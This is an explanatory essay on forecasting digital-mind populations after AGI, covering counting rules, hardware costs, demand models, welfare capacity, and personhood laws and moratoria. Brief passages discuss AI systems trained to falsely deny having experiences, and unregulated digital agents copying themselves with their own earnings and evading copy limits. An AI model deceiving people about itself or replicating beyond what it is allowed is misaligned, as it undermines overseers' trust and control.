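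Shiller counts individuals by the role they play for users, and he also expects each one to have a fairly coherent perspective of its own. Here his rule would probably give 1,000 if each user regards the friend as theirs, and 250 if the users know that they share it. He cites 2025 papers by Chalmers and by Christopher Register, along with one of his own, on how hard it is to tell individual moral patients apart. His rule suits virtual friends and assistants, whose number depends on human demand, but it works less well for a thousand copies of an AGI that do research for one another and never interact with a user.

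Uploads raise fewer of these problems. Each has its own synapses, which change as it learns, so one running instance normally has one stream of thought and one lasting character. The choice of unit therefore matters most for machine-learning systems, which experts expect to come first.

### Pausing, forking and merging

Virtual friends spend most of their time switched off. When a user stops typing, the computer stores the conversation and runs another friend instead. If each friend is active for one hour a day and those hours are spread evenly across the day, a cluster that can run 580,000 copies at once could host 14 million friends. If a quarter of the users want to talk in the same hour each evening, it could host only 2.3 million.

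Whether a census should include the friends who are switched off depends on what the forecast is for. A country's population includes people who are asleep or under anaesthetic, and a friend who will resume tomorrow seems similar, but a file that nobody intends to run again does not. One workable rule is to count everyone who has run in the past month and to report separately how many are running at a typical moment.

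Forking means copying a mind and letting both copies run separately. Forking an AI model takes almost no extra computation, because the branches can share stored results up to the point where they split. Some reasoning systems try many approaches to a problem in parallel and keep only the best. If every branch were a person, a system that tried 64 approaches would create 63 extra people and end 63 lives within minutes. That seems absurd when the branches differ by a few paragraphs of thought, but much less so for two copies of an upload who have lived apart for a year and made different friends. A forecaster could count a branch as a new person only after it has run separately for some minimum time, such as a day, but any such limit is arbitrary. The choice of limit affects the cumulative total far more than the population on a given date.

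Two copies of a virtual friend can merge if each writes a summary of what it has learned to the same memory file and a single friend continues with both. This reduces the population by one but loses very little. Merging two uploads would be far harder, because their synapses would have changed in different ways and nobody knows how to combine the changes. Owners could copy uploads more easily than merge them, so the number of uploads might tend to grow even if the amount of work for them stayed the same.

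### Speed versus number

A digital person who runs at ten times human speed has ten years of experience in one calendar year. She counts as one person but needs as much computing power as ten people running at human speed. She may need even more, because chips use memory most efficiently when they serve many conversations at once, and very fast responses require serving fewer at a time.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in April 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. If the copies are people, that is a million people, or the equivalent of 50 million at human speed. One million is the right figure for deciding how many votes or legal guardians they would need, but 50 million is a better guide to how much experience they would have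 in a year.

Neither number measures their labour very well. One researcher at 50 times human speed can complete a long chain of steps that 50 ordinary researchers could not divide among themselves. Epoch AI argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work may limit progress even with millions of virtual researchers. A company facing this limit would accept fewer copies to make each one faster, so hardware that could run a billion people at human speed might run far fewer.

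Slow digital people distort a head count in the opposite direction. If uploads required simulating the chemistry inside each cell, 10²¹ FLOP/s would run one person at 1/10,000 of human speed, and that person would experience about 53 minutes in a year. A census would count them the same as someone who had experienced the whole year.

### Shiller's trait score

Shiller also offers a way to count some minds as more than others. He scores a system as 1, 2 or 3 on each of the five traits in his definition. He then squares the total and divides by 225, the square of the highest possible total:

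**degree of mindedness = (sum of the five scores)² ÷ 225**

A virtual friend might score 3 for personality, 2 each for goals, learning and intelligence, and 1 for navigating an environment. Its total is 10 and its degree of mindedness is 100/225, or 44%, so 1,000 such friends amount to about 444 full minds. A chatbot that scores 3 for intelligence and 1 for everything else has a total of 7 and a degree of 22%.

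He squares the total because the traits reinforce one another. For example, a system that can navigate complex surroundings has more use for its goals. But he gives no reason to square the total rather than raise it to some other power. Cubing it would make the friend nearly three times as minded as the chatbot.

The scale has no zero, which matters more for large populations. A system with the lowest score on every trait still totals 5 and gets 11%, so nine of the simplest programs add up to one complete mind. A forecaster who applied the score to every program would count an enormous population of digital minds today. The score makes sense only if the forecaster first excludes systems that lack most of the traits, as Shiller's definition does. The scores also measure how much a system appears to have a mind, so they are more useful for predicting how the public will react to it than for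 judging how much it can suffer.

### Counting welfare capacity instead of heads

Caviola and Saad avoid choosing whether to count models, instances, conversations or characters by asking about collective welfare capacity. If a thousand conversations can together gain or lose as much welfare as a thousand humans, the total is the same whether they are a thousand minds or one very large one. The same unit can account for differences in speed, if a mind that has ten times as much experience in a year can also gain or lose ten times as much welfare.

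Counting by welfare capacity also allows for beings that each matter far more than one human. Caviola and Saad call digital minds with more than 1,000 times the human capacity for welfare super-beneficiaries. A hundred of them with 10,000 times the human capacity would count for as much as a million people, but would add only a hundred to a head count. Most participants in the survey doubted that super-beneficiaries would contribute much to total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind.

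But the method needs several assumptions that a head count does not. Forecasters need a theory of welfare to compare how much a human and a language model can benefit or be harmed, since the two have almost nothing in common physically. Shiller points out that future systems might have few or no conscious experiences but strong desires. Their capacity for welfare could be zero if welfare consists of pleasure and pain, but greater than a human's if it consists of getting what one wants. Two forecasters could therefore agree about all the hardware and software in 2035 and still disagree about the total.

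How we divide the system into minds still matters to some extent. Suppose a thousand conversations with one model all go badly in the same way. If each conversation is a separate subject, there are a thousand instances of suffering. If the model is the only subject, there might be just one, no worse than a single bad conversation. The total suffering is the same either way only if a larger mind's capacity for suffering grows in proportion to the number of conversations it holds, and nobody has shown that it does.

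Copies with small welfare capacities are also hard to count. If each of the 580,000 copies in the earlier example had 1% of a human's welfare capacity, together they would count as 5,800 humans. The same copies would count as zero under the human-level threshold in Caviola and Saad's survey. Caviola and Saad set that threshold because people disagree widely about how much large numbers of minds with small welfare capacities matter.

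Welfare capacity also differs from actual welfare. A million digital people with a human capacity for joy and misery would have the same total capacity whether they were all in a neutral state or all in agony. To convert a forecast of total capacity into a number of people, one has to assume how much capacity the average digital person has. A total equal to that of a billion humans could mean a billion digital people with human capacity or a million with a thousand times as much, so the survey's medians are not forecasts of population.

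## How much hardware would be used for digital people

Chips have many other uses, so a forecaster has to judge who would pay to run digital people and how many they would want. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagines an economy in which uploads are copied for their labour until another copy would earn too little to cover the cost of its hardware. Shiller instead estimates how many artificial companions, assistants and workers people will want. Hanson's reasoning implies that digital people would occupy most of the world's chips, while in Shiller's main scenarios they occupy 0.01% or 0.1%.

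### Copying workers until the wage equals the cost

Suppose an upload costs $22,000 a year to run and can do a desk job that pays $100,000 a year. Whoever controls the file, whether an employer, an investor or the upload herself, gains $78,000 a year by running another copy. Each new copy has to take slightly less valuable work, so the wage falls as the number of copies rises. Copying stops when the wage barely covers hardware and upkeep. Hanson therefore expects most uploads to earn little more than they need to keep running.

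The $22,000 is the price of renting one H100 chip for a year, at roughly $2.50 an hour in 2026. The chip's peak 16-bit speed matches Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain. The rent is plausible because it covers the owner's costs of about $1.71 an hour. The chip and its share of a data centre cost $50,000, or $1.43 an hour over four years, and electricity adds about 28 cents an hour.

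To estimate the population from the cost, suppose 100 million humans do this kind of desk work and employers spend $10 trillion a year on it whatever the wage. Halving the wage then doubles the number of jobs. The table assumes that all 100 million humans keep working.

| Uploads | All workers | Yearly wage | Yearly gain from one more copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | $100,000 | $78,000 |
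| 50 million | 150 million | $67,000 | $45,000 |
| 100 million | 200 million | $50,000 | $28,000 |
| 355 million | 455 million | $22,000 | None |

Copying stops at 355 million uploads, or at 455 million if all the humans leave for other work. The result is sensitive to the inputs. If halving the wage quadrupled the number of jobs, there would be about 2.1 billion workers. If chips reached only 30% of their peak speed, each upload would cost $73,000 a year and copying would stop at about 37 million.

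Few employers would use digital people if running one took far more compute than a human's wage could buy. An upload that needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating spiking neurons, would cost $22 million a year, while a human does the same work for $100,000. If computing per dollar improved at its usual 30% a year, the cost would take about 21 years to fall to the human's wage. Memory could be just as expensive. An upload whose synapses filled 500 B200 chips would have to work about 250 times as fast as a human to cover the cost of renting them, which might be possible if the chips could fetch the data quickly enough.

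In the first few years, the supply of chips would probably run out before copying pushed the wage down to $22,000. About 50 million H100-equivalents might exist by the end of 2026. If all of them ran uploads, the wage would still be $67,000, and chip owners could raise the rent to about $7.60 an hour. Most other users could not afford that, so the share of chips allocated to uploads would approach 100%, apart from the computing the uploads needed for their own tools. High rents would also encourage companies to make more chips.

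All this requires uploads to arrive well before any other kind of AGI. Hanson argues that human intelligence may long remain too complicated to build from scratch, but engineers could copy a brain without understanding it. Governments would also have to leave copying almost unregulated, since a limit on copies or a minimum wage would stop the copying early. And some people would have to agree to be copied into a life of hard work for low pay.

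Finding volunteers is the easiest condition to meet. Copies of one capable accountant could in principle fill every accounting job, and Hanson expects most uploads to be copies of a few hundred people. If the best candidates refused, employers could copy someone slightly less able, so the number of uploads might hardly change even if almost everyone found the idea repellent.

### If AGI does the work instead

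Forecasters put the chance of uploading before AGI at about 0.5%, so Hanson's scenario, in which uploads come first, now looks unlikely. If an AGI the size of Llama-3 405B could do the same desk work as an upload, it would need about a twelfth of the computing that an upload needs on Carlsmith's estimate. At the same chip efficiency, it would cost about $1,800 a year. Competition would push the wage down towards that amount, and anyone who ran an upload for its labour would lose about $20,000 a year.

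Uploads would compete with AGI workers for the same chips. A chip owner who can run either one upload or twelve AGI workers will choose the upload only if a customer wants that particular person, such as a celebrity, a company's founder or a dead parent. Less productive workers can still find jobs by specialising in what they do relatively well, but this doesn't protect uploads when their chips could run AGI instead. It may protect biological humans for a while, because their brains can't be used as AGI hardware.

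Hanson's reasoning about copying still applies to the AGI. At $1,800 each, the same $10 trillion would pay for about 5.6 billion AGI workers, running on the same number of chips as 455 million uploads. If those workers are persons, digital people would again take up most of the hardware. If they are not, the labour market might create no digital people. According to *Digital Minds*, an incentive to build conscious AI could lead to "a very rapid population explosion" unless something held it back, because the software is easy to copy. But employers would have that incentive only if consciousness improved the work.

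Shiller describes a possibility between these extremes, in which specialised tools with no personality do most of the work and a few person-like systems set priorities and coordinate the tools. If one chip ran overseers for every thousand that ran tools, digital minds would use about 0.1% of the hardware, even in an economy that had automated all its office work.

### Estimating demand one role at a time

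Shiller assumes that people will build digital minds for particular purposes, so he estimates demand for each purpose separately. Some digital minds would fill social roles, such as virtual friends, tutors and pets. Others would do jobs, such as personal assistant, office employee, researcher and robot labourer. More speculative kinds include characters in games, AI replicas of the dead, independent agents and "simulants", who live in simulated worlds for entertainment or research.

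For each role, he sets ranges for the date of the first good product, the number of potential customers and how quickly they adopt it. A computer then draws a value from each range, calculates the number of minds in each year to 2050, and repeats this many times. He gives the full inputs for robot pets. These pets would probably not be persons, but the calculation works the same way for virtual friends or employees. The last column below shows one value from each range, for a world with a billion pet owners.

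| Input | Range for robot pets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First good product | 50% around 2028–2032, 50% never | 2030 |
| Potential customers | 5–25% of pet owners | 150 million |
| Growth in potential customers | About 4% a year | 4% a year |
| Share who buy at the start | 0.25–2% | 0.7% |
| Yearly growth in that share | −10% to 150% | 70% |
| Highest share who ever buy | 10–30% | 20% |
| Robots per customer | 1 or 2 | 1.2 on average |
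| Share of robots that count as minds | 100% | 100% |

In 2030, 0.7% of 150 million people buy an average of 1.2 robots each, for a total of about 1.3 million. By 2035, the potential market has grown to 183 million people and about 10% of them have bought robots, bringing the total to 22 million. The share of people who have bought robots reaches its 20% ceiling in 2037. After that, the number of robots grows only as fast as the market, to about 79 million in 2050.

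The growth rate has a large effect in the early years but a much smaller one later. If the share of buyers grew by 20% a year instead of 70%, there would be fewer than 4 million robots in 2035, but still 79 million in 2050, because adoption would have reached the same ceiling by then. A forecast for five years after AGI therefore depends far more on the speed of adoption than on the eventual size of the market.

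His published results for robot pets don't fit these inputs. They give a median of 104 million in 2050, but if half of the simulated futures contain no robot pets, the median should be close to zero. He may have used a different assumption about the launch date in the model itself.

### Why the median and the mean differ

Adding up all the roles gives these totals:

| Year | Median | Mean | High |
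|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 43 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 8.0 billion | 63 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

The mean is 55 times the median in 2030 and nine or ten times from 2035 on. Companions and personal assistants make up most of the median, while office workers and simulated people contribute most to the mean.

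Companions and assistants need little new technology, and companies already sell early versions, so most simulated futures contain a fair number of them. But their number is limited by the human population, because people have limited time for friends and tutors. The number of digital researchers or inhabitants of simulated worlds has no similar limit. However, Shiller thinks it quite likely that companies will automate office work without building anything person-like, and simulated people meet no obvious need. These groups are therefore absent from most simulated futures, though enormous in a few.

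Office employees show how much this matters. The median for them is zero in every year, but the mean reaches 1.3 billion in 2050.

The total medians are also probably too low, because Shiller adds up the medians of the separate roles. Suppose two roles each have an independent 40% chance of producing a billion minds, and otherwise produce none. Each has a median of zero, so the sum of their medians is zero. But there is a 64% chance that at least one produces a billion, so the median for both together is a billion. The "high" column is too high, because it adds up the 97.5th percentiles of the roles, which they would all have to reach at once.

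The model may count some minds more than once. One AI might be a person's friend, therapist and secretary, but the model treats these as three minds. The detailed results also appear to contain a copying error. The figures for virtual tutors and personal assistants are identical, with a median of 204 million each in 2035, although the total for all roles that year is only 253 million.

The number of digital minds in each role is also a poor guide to how much hardware that role would use. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, or one hour in 28. He expects a virtual researcher to work continuously at ten times human speed. If both use the same model, one researcher needs as much computing as 280 friends. Researchers could therefore use most of the hardware devoted to digital minds while making up a small part of the population.

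Public attitudes could change all the totals. Companies might give personalities to products that don't need them if people enjoy dealing with person-like machines, or make the machines blander if people find them disturbing. Companies selling artificial workers already have a reason to make them blander, because they won't want their products to look like slaves. The totals also depend on income. Shiller assumes that the global middle class will keep growing, but AGI could eliminate the wages people would have spent on companions.

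### From 0.001% to 10% of the hardware

Shiller's hardware-based estimate uses an allocation share between 0.001% and 10%, and he thinks 0.001% to 0.1% is most likely. He admits the limits aren't "particularly principled". The lowest value would fit a world in which digital minds are a niche product or only oversee other software. The highest might be right if imitating the human brain turns out to be the best way to build AGI, so that much of the world's AI is person-like.

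The percentages are low partly because they are shares of the theoretical peak computing power of all the world's chips. Some chips will sit unused in phones or military drones, and even busy ones rarely reach full speed. If a third of the chips ran digital minds at 30% of their peak, the allocation share would be 10%. Hanson's economy could use nearly every chip and still have a share well below 100%. A forecaster who has already reduced the hardware stock to allow for idle or inefficient chips should use a higher share.

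The share of hardware used for digital people varies more in the near term than any other input in Shiller's hardware estimate. In 2030, his highest share is 10,000 times his lowest, while his highest hardware scenario has about 14 times as much computing power as his lowest. With his moderate hardware scenario and a mind the size of Llama-2 7B, the population that year ranges from 4.4 million to 44 billion depending on the share. With the human brain as the benchmark, it ranges from 6,160 to 61.6 million.

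The share of hardware used for digital people may also depend on how much hardware there is. Shiller suggests that people with plentiful computing may use it less effectively, and may find important uses for it other than digital minds. Either effect would lower the share in scenarios with more hardware, so holding the share fixed would make the range of population estimates too wide. But he also lists simulated worlds full of digital minds as a possible use for spare computing, which would raise the share.

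### Whether demand or hardware is the limit

Shiller argues that demand, rather than computing power, will probably limit the number of digital minds. He points out that chip makers have met demand for the past half-century, and that if they fell behind, higher prices would encourage them to produce more. The table compares his demand estimates for 2035 with the hardware in his moderate scenario. It assumes every mind is active at once.

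| Demand in 2035 | Share of hardware needed, Llama-2 7B | Share of hardware needed, human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 253 million | 0.005% | 3.4% |
| Mean, 2.5 billion | 0.05% | 34% |
| High, 20 billion | 0.4% | 270% |

There is easily enough hardware for small models. If digital people need as much computing as a brain, there is enough for the median estimate only because most companions would be switched off most of the time, and the high estimate would need more computing than the whole world has. Uploads would run short of hardware even sooner if memory is the limit.

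In 2025, Shiller thought the coming decades might bring far more computing than people could usefully spend on training and ordinary services. But there was a chip shortage in 2026, and demand seemed to be growing faster than supply. This doesn't refute his claim, because very little of that demand comes from anything resembling a digital person. But it suggests that other uses of AI can use up new chips as fast as companies make them, so digital people will have to compete with those uses.

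Cheap virtual companions could easily remain affordable if the rent for chips rose. If chips run at a tenth of their peak speed, a virtual friend that uses a model the size of Llama-2 7B and is active for six hours a week needs about $11 of computing a year. Tripling the rent would raise this to $33, an increase few subscribers would notice. With a model the size of Llama-3 405B, the yearly cost would rise from about $630 to $1,900, which is enough to put many people off.

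Simulated people have no subscribers to pay for them, and they run all day. On the larger model, each would cost about $18,000 a year, so a billion would cost $18 trillion, around a sixth of world output. Shiller accepts that limited computing may restrain the "more indulgent uses", but those uses contribute much of his mean. His claim is convincing for the companions that dominate the median, but much less so for the huge populations that raise the mean.

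Higher prices would eventually bring more chips, as he expects, but new factories take years to build. A shortage that began when AGI arrived could last for most of the five years before the count.

### Reasons other than profit

Some people would pay to run digital people who earned nothing, for example by uploading themselves to avoid death. Each would need only one running copy, perhaps with a few stored backups, which use no processing power. An endowment of about $730,000 earning 3% after inflation could cover the $22,000 annual cost indefinitely. Many people have that much money, so in the first years after AGI the number of such uploads would probably depend on how many brains could be scanned.

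Grief could also create demand for digital people. Shiller's forecast includes avatars that continue the lives or affairs of people who have died. These might be uploads, or models trained on a person's letters, recordings and other records. His median estimate is zero avatars in every year, and his mean for 2050 is about 344,000. Families might be satisfied with a convincing imitation, so even this small number could include very few uploads.

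Others may want digital children, or may see digital people as humanity's descendants. If each digital child needed one H100, as Carlsmith's benchmark implies, a million families with one child each would need a million H100s, about 2% of the number that might exist at the end of 2026. Families who wanted to raise the children themselves would be limited by their own time as much as by cost. Digital children who grew up faster than biological ones would spend much of their childhood away from their parents.

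Moral beliefs could lead people to create far larger digital populations. Total utilitarians believe a world is better the more happiness it contains, so creating happy people is good in itself. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss digital minds that might resemble Robert Nozick's "utility monsters", beings who gain vastly more from resources than others lose by giving them up. Nozick invented them to object that utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to sacrifice themselves for the monsters. A committed utilitarian might accept that conclusion and pay to create such beings.

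A foundation that spent $1 billion a year could support about 45,000 digital people at $22,000 each, while a group of governments that spent 1% of world output could support about 50 million. But there are reasons to expect fewer. Many people think that we should make existing people happy and have no duty to create new ones. Donors might also worry that they were paying for systems that feel nothing. Those who did want to maximise happiness might prefer a few beings with extraordinary capacities to millions of ordinary digital people.

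Donors might also wait before creating digital people. If computing per dollar improves by 30% a year, the same money will support nearly 14 times as many digital people after ten years. This gives a patient utilitarian a reason to create very few in the first five years after AGI, unless she fears that war or a change in the law will stop her from creating them later.

Finally, digital people might copy themselves because they want to. Shiller expects few "free agents", AIs that pursue their own goals without an assigned role, because there is little reason to build them and they could be dangerous. He notes that they might reproduce and become very numerous if nobody regulated them, but his model of consumer demand leaves out this possibility.

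Digital people could copy themselves quickly. Suppose a digital person owns herself, earns $100,000 a year and costs $22,000 a year to run. If she saves the difference, in less than four months she will have enough to run a copy for a year. If each copy does the same, there will be more than 100,000 of them after five years, provided they can find chips and wages stay high. But as their numbers grow, wages will fall towards the cost of hardware, as in Hanson's model.

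Very few digital people would need to want this. If ten out of a thousand copied themselves at that rate and the other 990 did not copy themselves at all, the ten would become more than a million in five years.

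## Legal and social permission

Even if chips are cheap and there is demand for digital people, governments can forbid them or limit their number. Governments can also raise the number, perhaps unintentionally, by making digital people cheaper to own. Four kinds of rule affect a forecast differently: a ban on creating digital people, a limit on copying them, a denial of legal personhood, and a grant of rights.

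### How each rule would change the number

A ban on creating digital people keeps their legal population at zero if it takes effect before the first one exists. If it comes later, lawmakers have to decide what happens to those already running. Few governments would want to order the deletion of a million people, so a late ban might only stop the number from growing.

A limit on copying could reduce the number of uploads almost as much as a ban, because copies would make up nearly all of the population. If researchers had scanned ten volunteers and the law allowed one running copy of each, there would be ten uploads, however many chips the world had. Lawmakers would find it harder to limit copies of an AI model, since they would first have to decide whether a model holding thousands of conversations at once counts as one copy or thousands.

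Denying digital people legal personhood wouldn't stop anyone from creating them. A legal person is a human or other entity, such as a corporation, that can hold legal rights and duties. A digital person without that status would probably be property. Her owner could keep her earnings and delete her when the work ran out, so owning her would be more profitable than employing someone with rights. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) argues that treating animals, nature or machines as nonpersons makes them easier to exploit.

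Denying digital people legal rights would also remove some sources of population growth. A digital person who can't own money can't save up to run copies of herself. Someone who hoped to survive death by uploading couldn't leave her savings to the upload, although human trustees might be able to hold the money and pay for the upload's hardware, as trustees sometimes hold money for a pet's care.

Rights generally make each digital person more expensive to employ. The table uses the earlier example, in which employers spend $10 trillion a year on desk work, 100 million humans keep their jobs and an upload costs $22,000 a year to run.

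| Rights of uploads | Lowest wage at which employers would run another upload | Uploads |
|---|---|---|
| None | $22,000 | 355 million |
| May refuse work and keep running at the employer's expense (a quarter refuse) | $29,300 | 321 million |
| Minimum wage of $40,000 | $40,000 | 150 million |

The minimum wage more than halves the total, while the right to refuse work lowers it by only a tenth, because the uploads who refuse still count as people.

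A right to continued running would mainly affect temporary copies. Without that right, a company that needs a worker for one year could pay $22,000 and then delete her. If it had to guarantee her hardware indefinitely, it would need to set aside about $730,000, unless she could find other work afterwards. The right would sharply reduce the number of digital people who ever exist, but it would reduce the population on a given date by less, since nobody could delete the people already created.

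Rights could raise the number of digital people in other ways. More people might volunteer for a scan if their uploads could own property and refuse work, and digital people who kept their own wages could pay for copies of themselves.

### The law in late 2026

No jurisdiction appears to ban or license the creation of conscious AI or uploads. In 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for the arrival of digital minds. Legislators in the United States have focused on personhood instead. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), they have introduced bills in 12 states since 2022 to rule out personhood for AI, and four states have enacted such bills.

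In 2022, Idaho became the first state to bar AI from legal personhood. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), artificial intelligence, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood", while existing corporations keep theirs. AI was almost an afterthought in the bill, whose sponsor, Liebman recounts, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

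Utah followed with a more detailed law. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, the legislature and other state bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, and defines personhood as having legal rights and obligations. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked a court to find the law vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

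The other two laws are narrower. North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361*, enacted in 2023, excludes AI from the definition of "person" in the state's code. Liebman points out that legislators removed a prohibition on AI personhood from the bill and kept only the definition, although AI Frontiers describes all four laws as bans on AI personhood. In April 2026 Tennessee adopted a definition of "person" that excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (2025).

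Other bills have stalled or are still pending. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI rules, so the personhood bill had apparently failed.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further than the laws already in force. As introduced, it would declare all AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. Anything an AI system earned would belong to the people responsible for it. But the bill would not prohibit building a conscious system, so Ohio companies could legally run a million digital people, which the state would classify as nonsentient property.

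The ban on serving as a director would close a possible loophole. AI Frontiers notes that the laws already passed don't address whether AI agents could run a corporation, which is a legal person. If they could, a group of digital people in Idaho might control a company that owned their chips and paid for new copies, even though none of them had any rights as individuals.

These laws could also affect uploads, although the debates have been about AI, animals and nature. Ohio's bill defines AI as any software or machine that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and produce outputs by computation, which describes an upload well. Tennessee's exclusion of software would also seem to cover uploads. Utah's law doesn't define AI, but it defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, and lawyers could dispute whether an upload still belongs to that species.

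The laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems already had no legal rights. They would matter more if digital people existed and asked a court for protection. The Regulatory Review notes that none of the laws contains a sunset clause, an expiry date that forces legislators to vote on the law again. So they will probably still be in force five years after AGI unless a court strikes them down or legislators repeal them.

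Judging by their motives, some sponsors might change their minds more easily than others. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents, and lawmakers could achieve that in other ways. Ohio's sponsor argues that only humans are made in God's image, so new evidence about machine consciousness is unlikely to persuade him.

Some governments regulate how human an AI product may seem. China's rules, in force since July 2026, apply to companies that offer human-like AI services. In New York, a law that the governor signed in October 2026 will bar chatbots from leading minors to believe that they are alive or have human emotions, according to Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027. Such laws could shrink the market for virtual friends, but they don't limit how many minds a company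 may run for other purposes. They could also make digital people harder to count, because a chatbot that did have emotions would not be allowed to tell minors about them.

### Metzinger's moratorium

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the best-known case for a ban in *Artificial Suffering* (2021). He proposes a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argues that nobody knows which physical systems can suffer, and that we might not recognise suffering in a system very different from an animal, so engineers might create it by accident. Copying could then turn one badly designed mind into millions of suffering minds before anyone noticed.

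Metzinger gives more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. A critic who weighs them equally could reply that a moratorium would also prevent millions of good lives. But this objection is weaker against a temporary ban, because people could still create happy digital minds after 2050, and would probably know more about how to do it.

A more practical difficulty is deciding what to ban. Without an accepted test for consciousness, "knowingly risks" could cover every large AI model or almost none. A company could avoid the ban by not investigating whether its models have experiences, or by training them to deny having any. Caviola and Saad asked experts what share of digital minds would systematically and falsely deny having experiences ten years after the first one. The median answer was 11.5%, and a ban would give companies a reason to increase that share.

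Participants in the same survey rated a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, and were told to ignore whether it could be enforced. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the median was 5, and only 8 of 65 considered it bad. Supporters thought it would allow time to understand consciousness and design happier minds, while the world could still benefit from AI that isn't conscious. But the sample was not representative, and the instruction to ignore enforcement removed one of the main objections.

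Some participants feared that a ban would lead to a compute overhang, in which computing capacity keeps growing while digital people are banned. In Shiller's moderate scenario, 0.1% of the world's AI computing capacity could run 7.5 million digital people in 2035 and 31 million in 2045, assuming each needs Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If a moratorium ended in 2040, the first digital people could multiply much faster than if they had arrived ten years earlier, and institutions would have no experience with a small population. But ten years of preparation might be more useful than experience with an early population whose suffering nobody knew how to detect.

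### Limits on copying

Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that fast, cheap copying would undermine institutions designed for slow human reproduction. Democracies give each adult one vote, and many support anyone who can't support themselves. If every copy had these rights, whoever made the most copies could win elections and use up the welfare budget. Their argument implies that a society that gives digital people equal rights may also have to limit their reproduction.

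Buying votes this way would be cheap. At $22,000 a year, the hardware for one upload costs about $60 a day. If copies could vote as soon as they existed, a candidate with a loyal upload could run ten million extra voters on election day for about $600 million, provided that enough chips were available to rent. Government payments would create a similar incentive. If every resident, copies included, received $30,000 a year, anyone who controlled an upload could make $8,000 a year from each new copy, and would have reason to keep copying until the money or the chips ran out.

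A limit would have to cover everyone, because a few eager copiers would soon outnumber the rest.

One objection to a legal limit on creating people is that most societies treat the decision to have children as a basic freedom, and have learned from forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy how much harm governments do when they override it. A limit that applied only to digital people might also be discriminatory, but a single rule for everyone could avoid this. A rule that each person could create at most one new person a year would affect very few humans. Under that rule, a thousand digital people could grow to at most 32,000 in five years. At the rate in the earlier example of self-copying, they would exceed 100 million in the same period.

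Another reply to Shulman and Bostrom's argument is that governments could change the institutions instead of capping the population. They could make copies wait 18 years to vote, divide one vote among all the copies of a person, or require whoever makes a copy to pay for its upkeep. AI Frontiers suggests a ban on AI voting as a narrower alternative to denying AIs all legal status. Measures like these would protect elections and budgets without a cap, so even a forecaster who accepts the argument shouldn't assume that a cap will follow.

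Limits on copying would also be hard to enforce. A country that limited copying could lose business to one that didn't, and an extra copy on a private server is much easier to hide than a child. Limits would work best for digital people who needed something from the state, such as a vote or a bank account, because they would have to register.

### What human cloning suggests

Human reproductive cloning shows that a ban on making a certain kind of person can hold for decades. In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. The United States still has no federal ban, but nobody has verifiably produced a cloned child.

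The law may be only part of the reason that no one is known to have cloned a human. Cloning works badly in primates. When Chinese scientists produced the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly the sheep, in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants. A doctor who tried this with humans would risk many miscarriages and perhaps severely ill babies. Demand is also small, because a couple who want a child can nearly always find a better way to have one. A ban on digital people could face far more pressure, since a company might earn a fortune by breaking it.

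If a technology works well enough, someone may use it even where it is prohibited. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, against Chinese regulations and the advice of most of his profession. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. His work led to the birth of three children in all, but someone who broke a ban on creating digital people could create millions of them.

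The comparison works better for making the first upload than for controlling the copies. Inspectors could probably detect an attempt to scan a human brain, because it would take thousands of microscopes and a volunteer who dies in the process. But once someone has a working upload, they could store the file on ordinary equipment and secretly move it across a border. A ban on uploading would therefore have to prevent the first scan.

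The comparison with human cloning is weakest for machine-learning systems. An AI company might create a conscious system without knowing it while trying to build a better assistant, but nobody would clone a baby unknowingly. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey were split on whether people would create digital minds deliberately or as a by-product of other work. A company could also spend years disputing whether its system was conscious, while everyone would agree that a cloned baby was a person.

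### Public opinion

Americans seem more willing to ban sentient AI than to give it rights. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, polled 3,500 US adults in 2021 and 2023 for its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which described sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences. In 2023, 69% of respondents supported a ban on sentient AI and 38% supported legal rights for it. The two views are compatible, since someone can hope that nobody creates sentient AI but want the law to protect any that exists.

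Survey respondents give up nothing by supporting a ban, and people tend to agree with statements that interviewers put to them. Respondents might answer differently if a ban meant losing an AI assistant they used every day. They might also feel differently about an upload of someone they knew than about "sentient AI", so the 69% figure is weak evidence of support for a ban on uploading.

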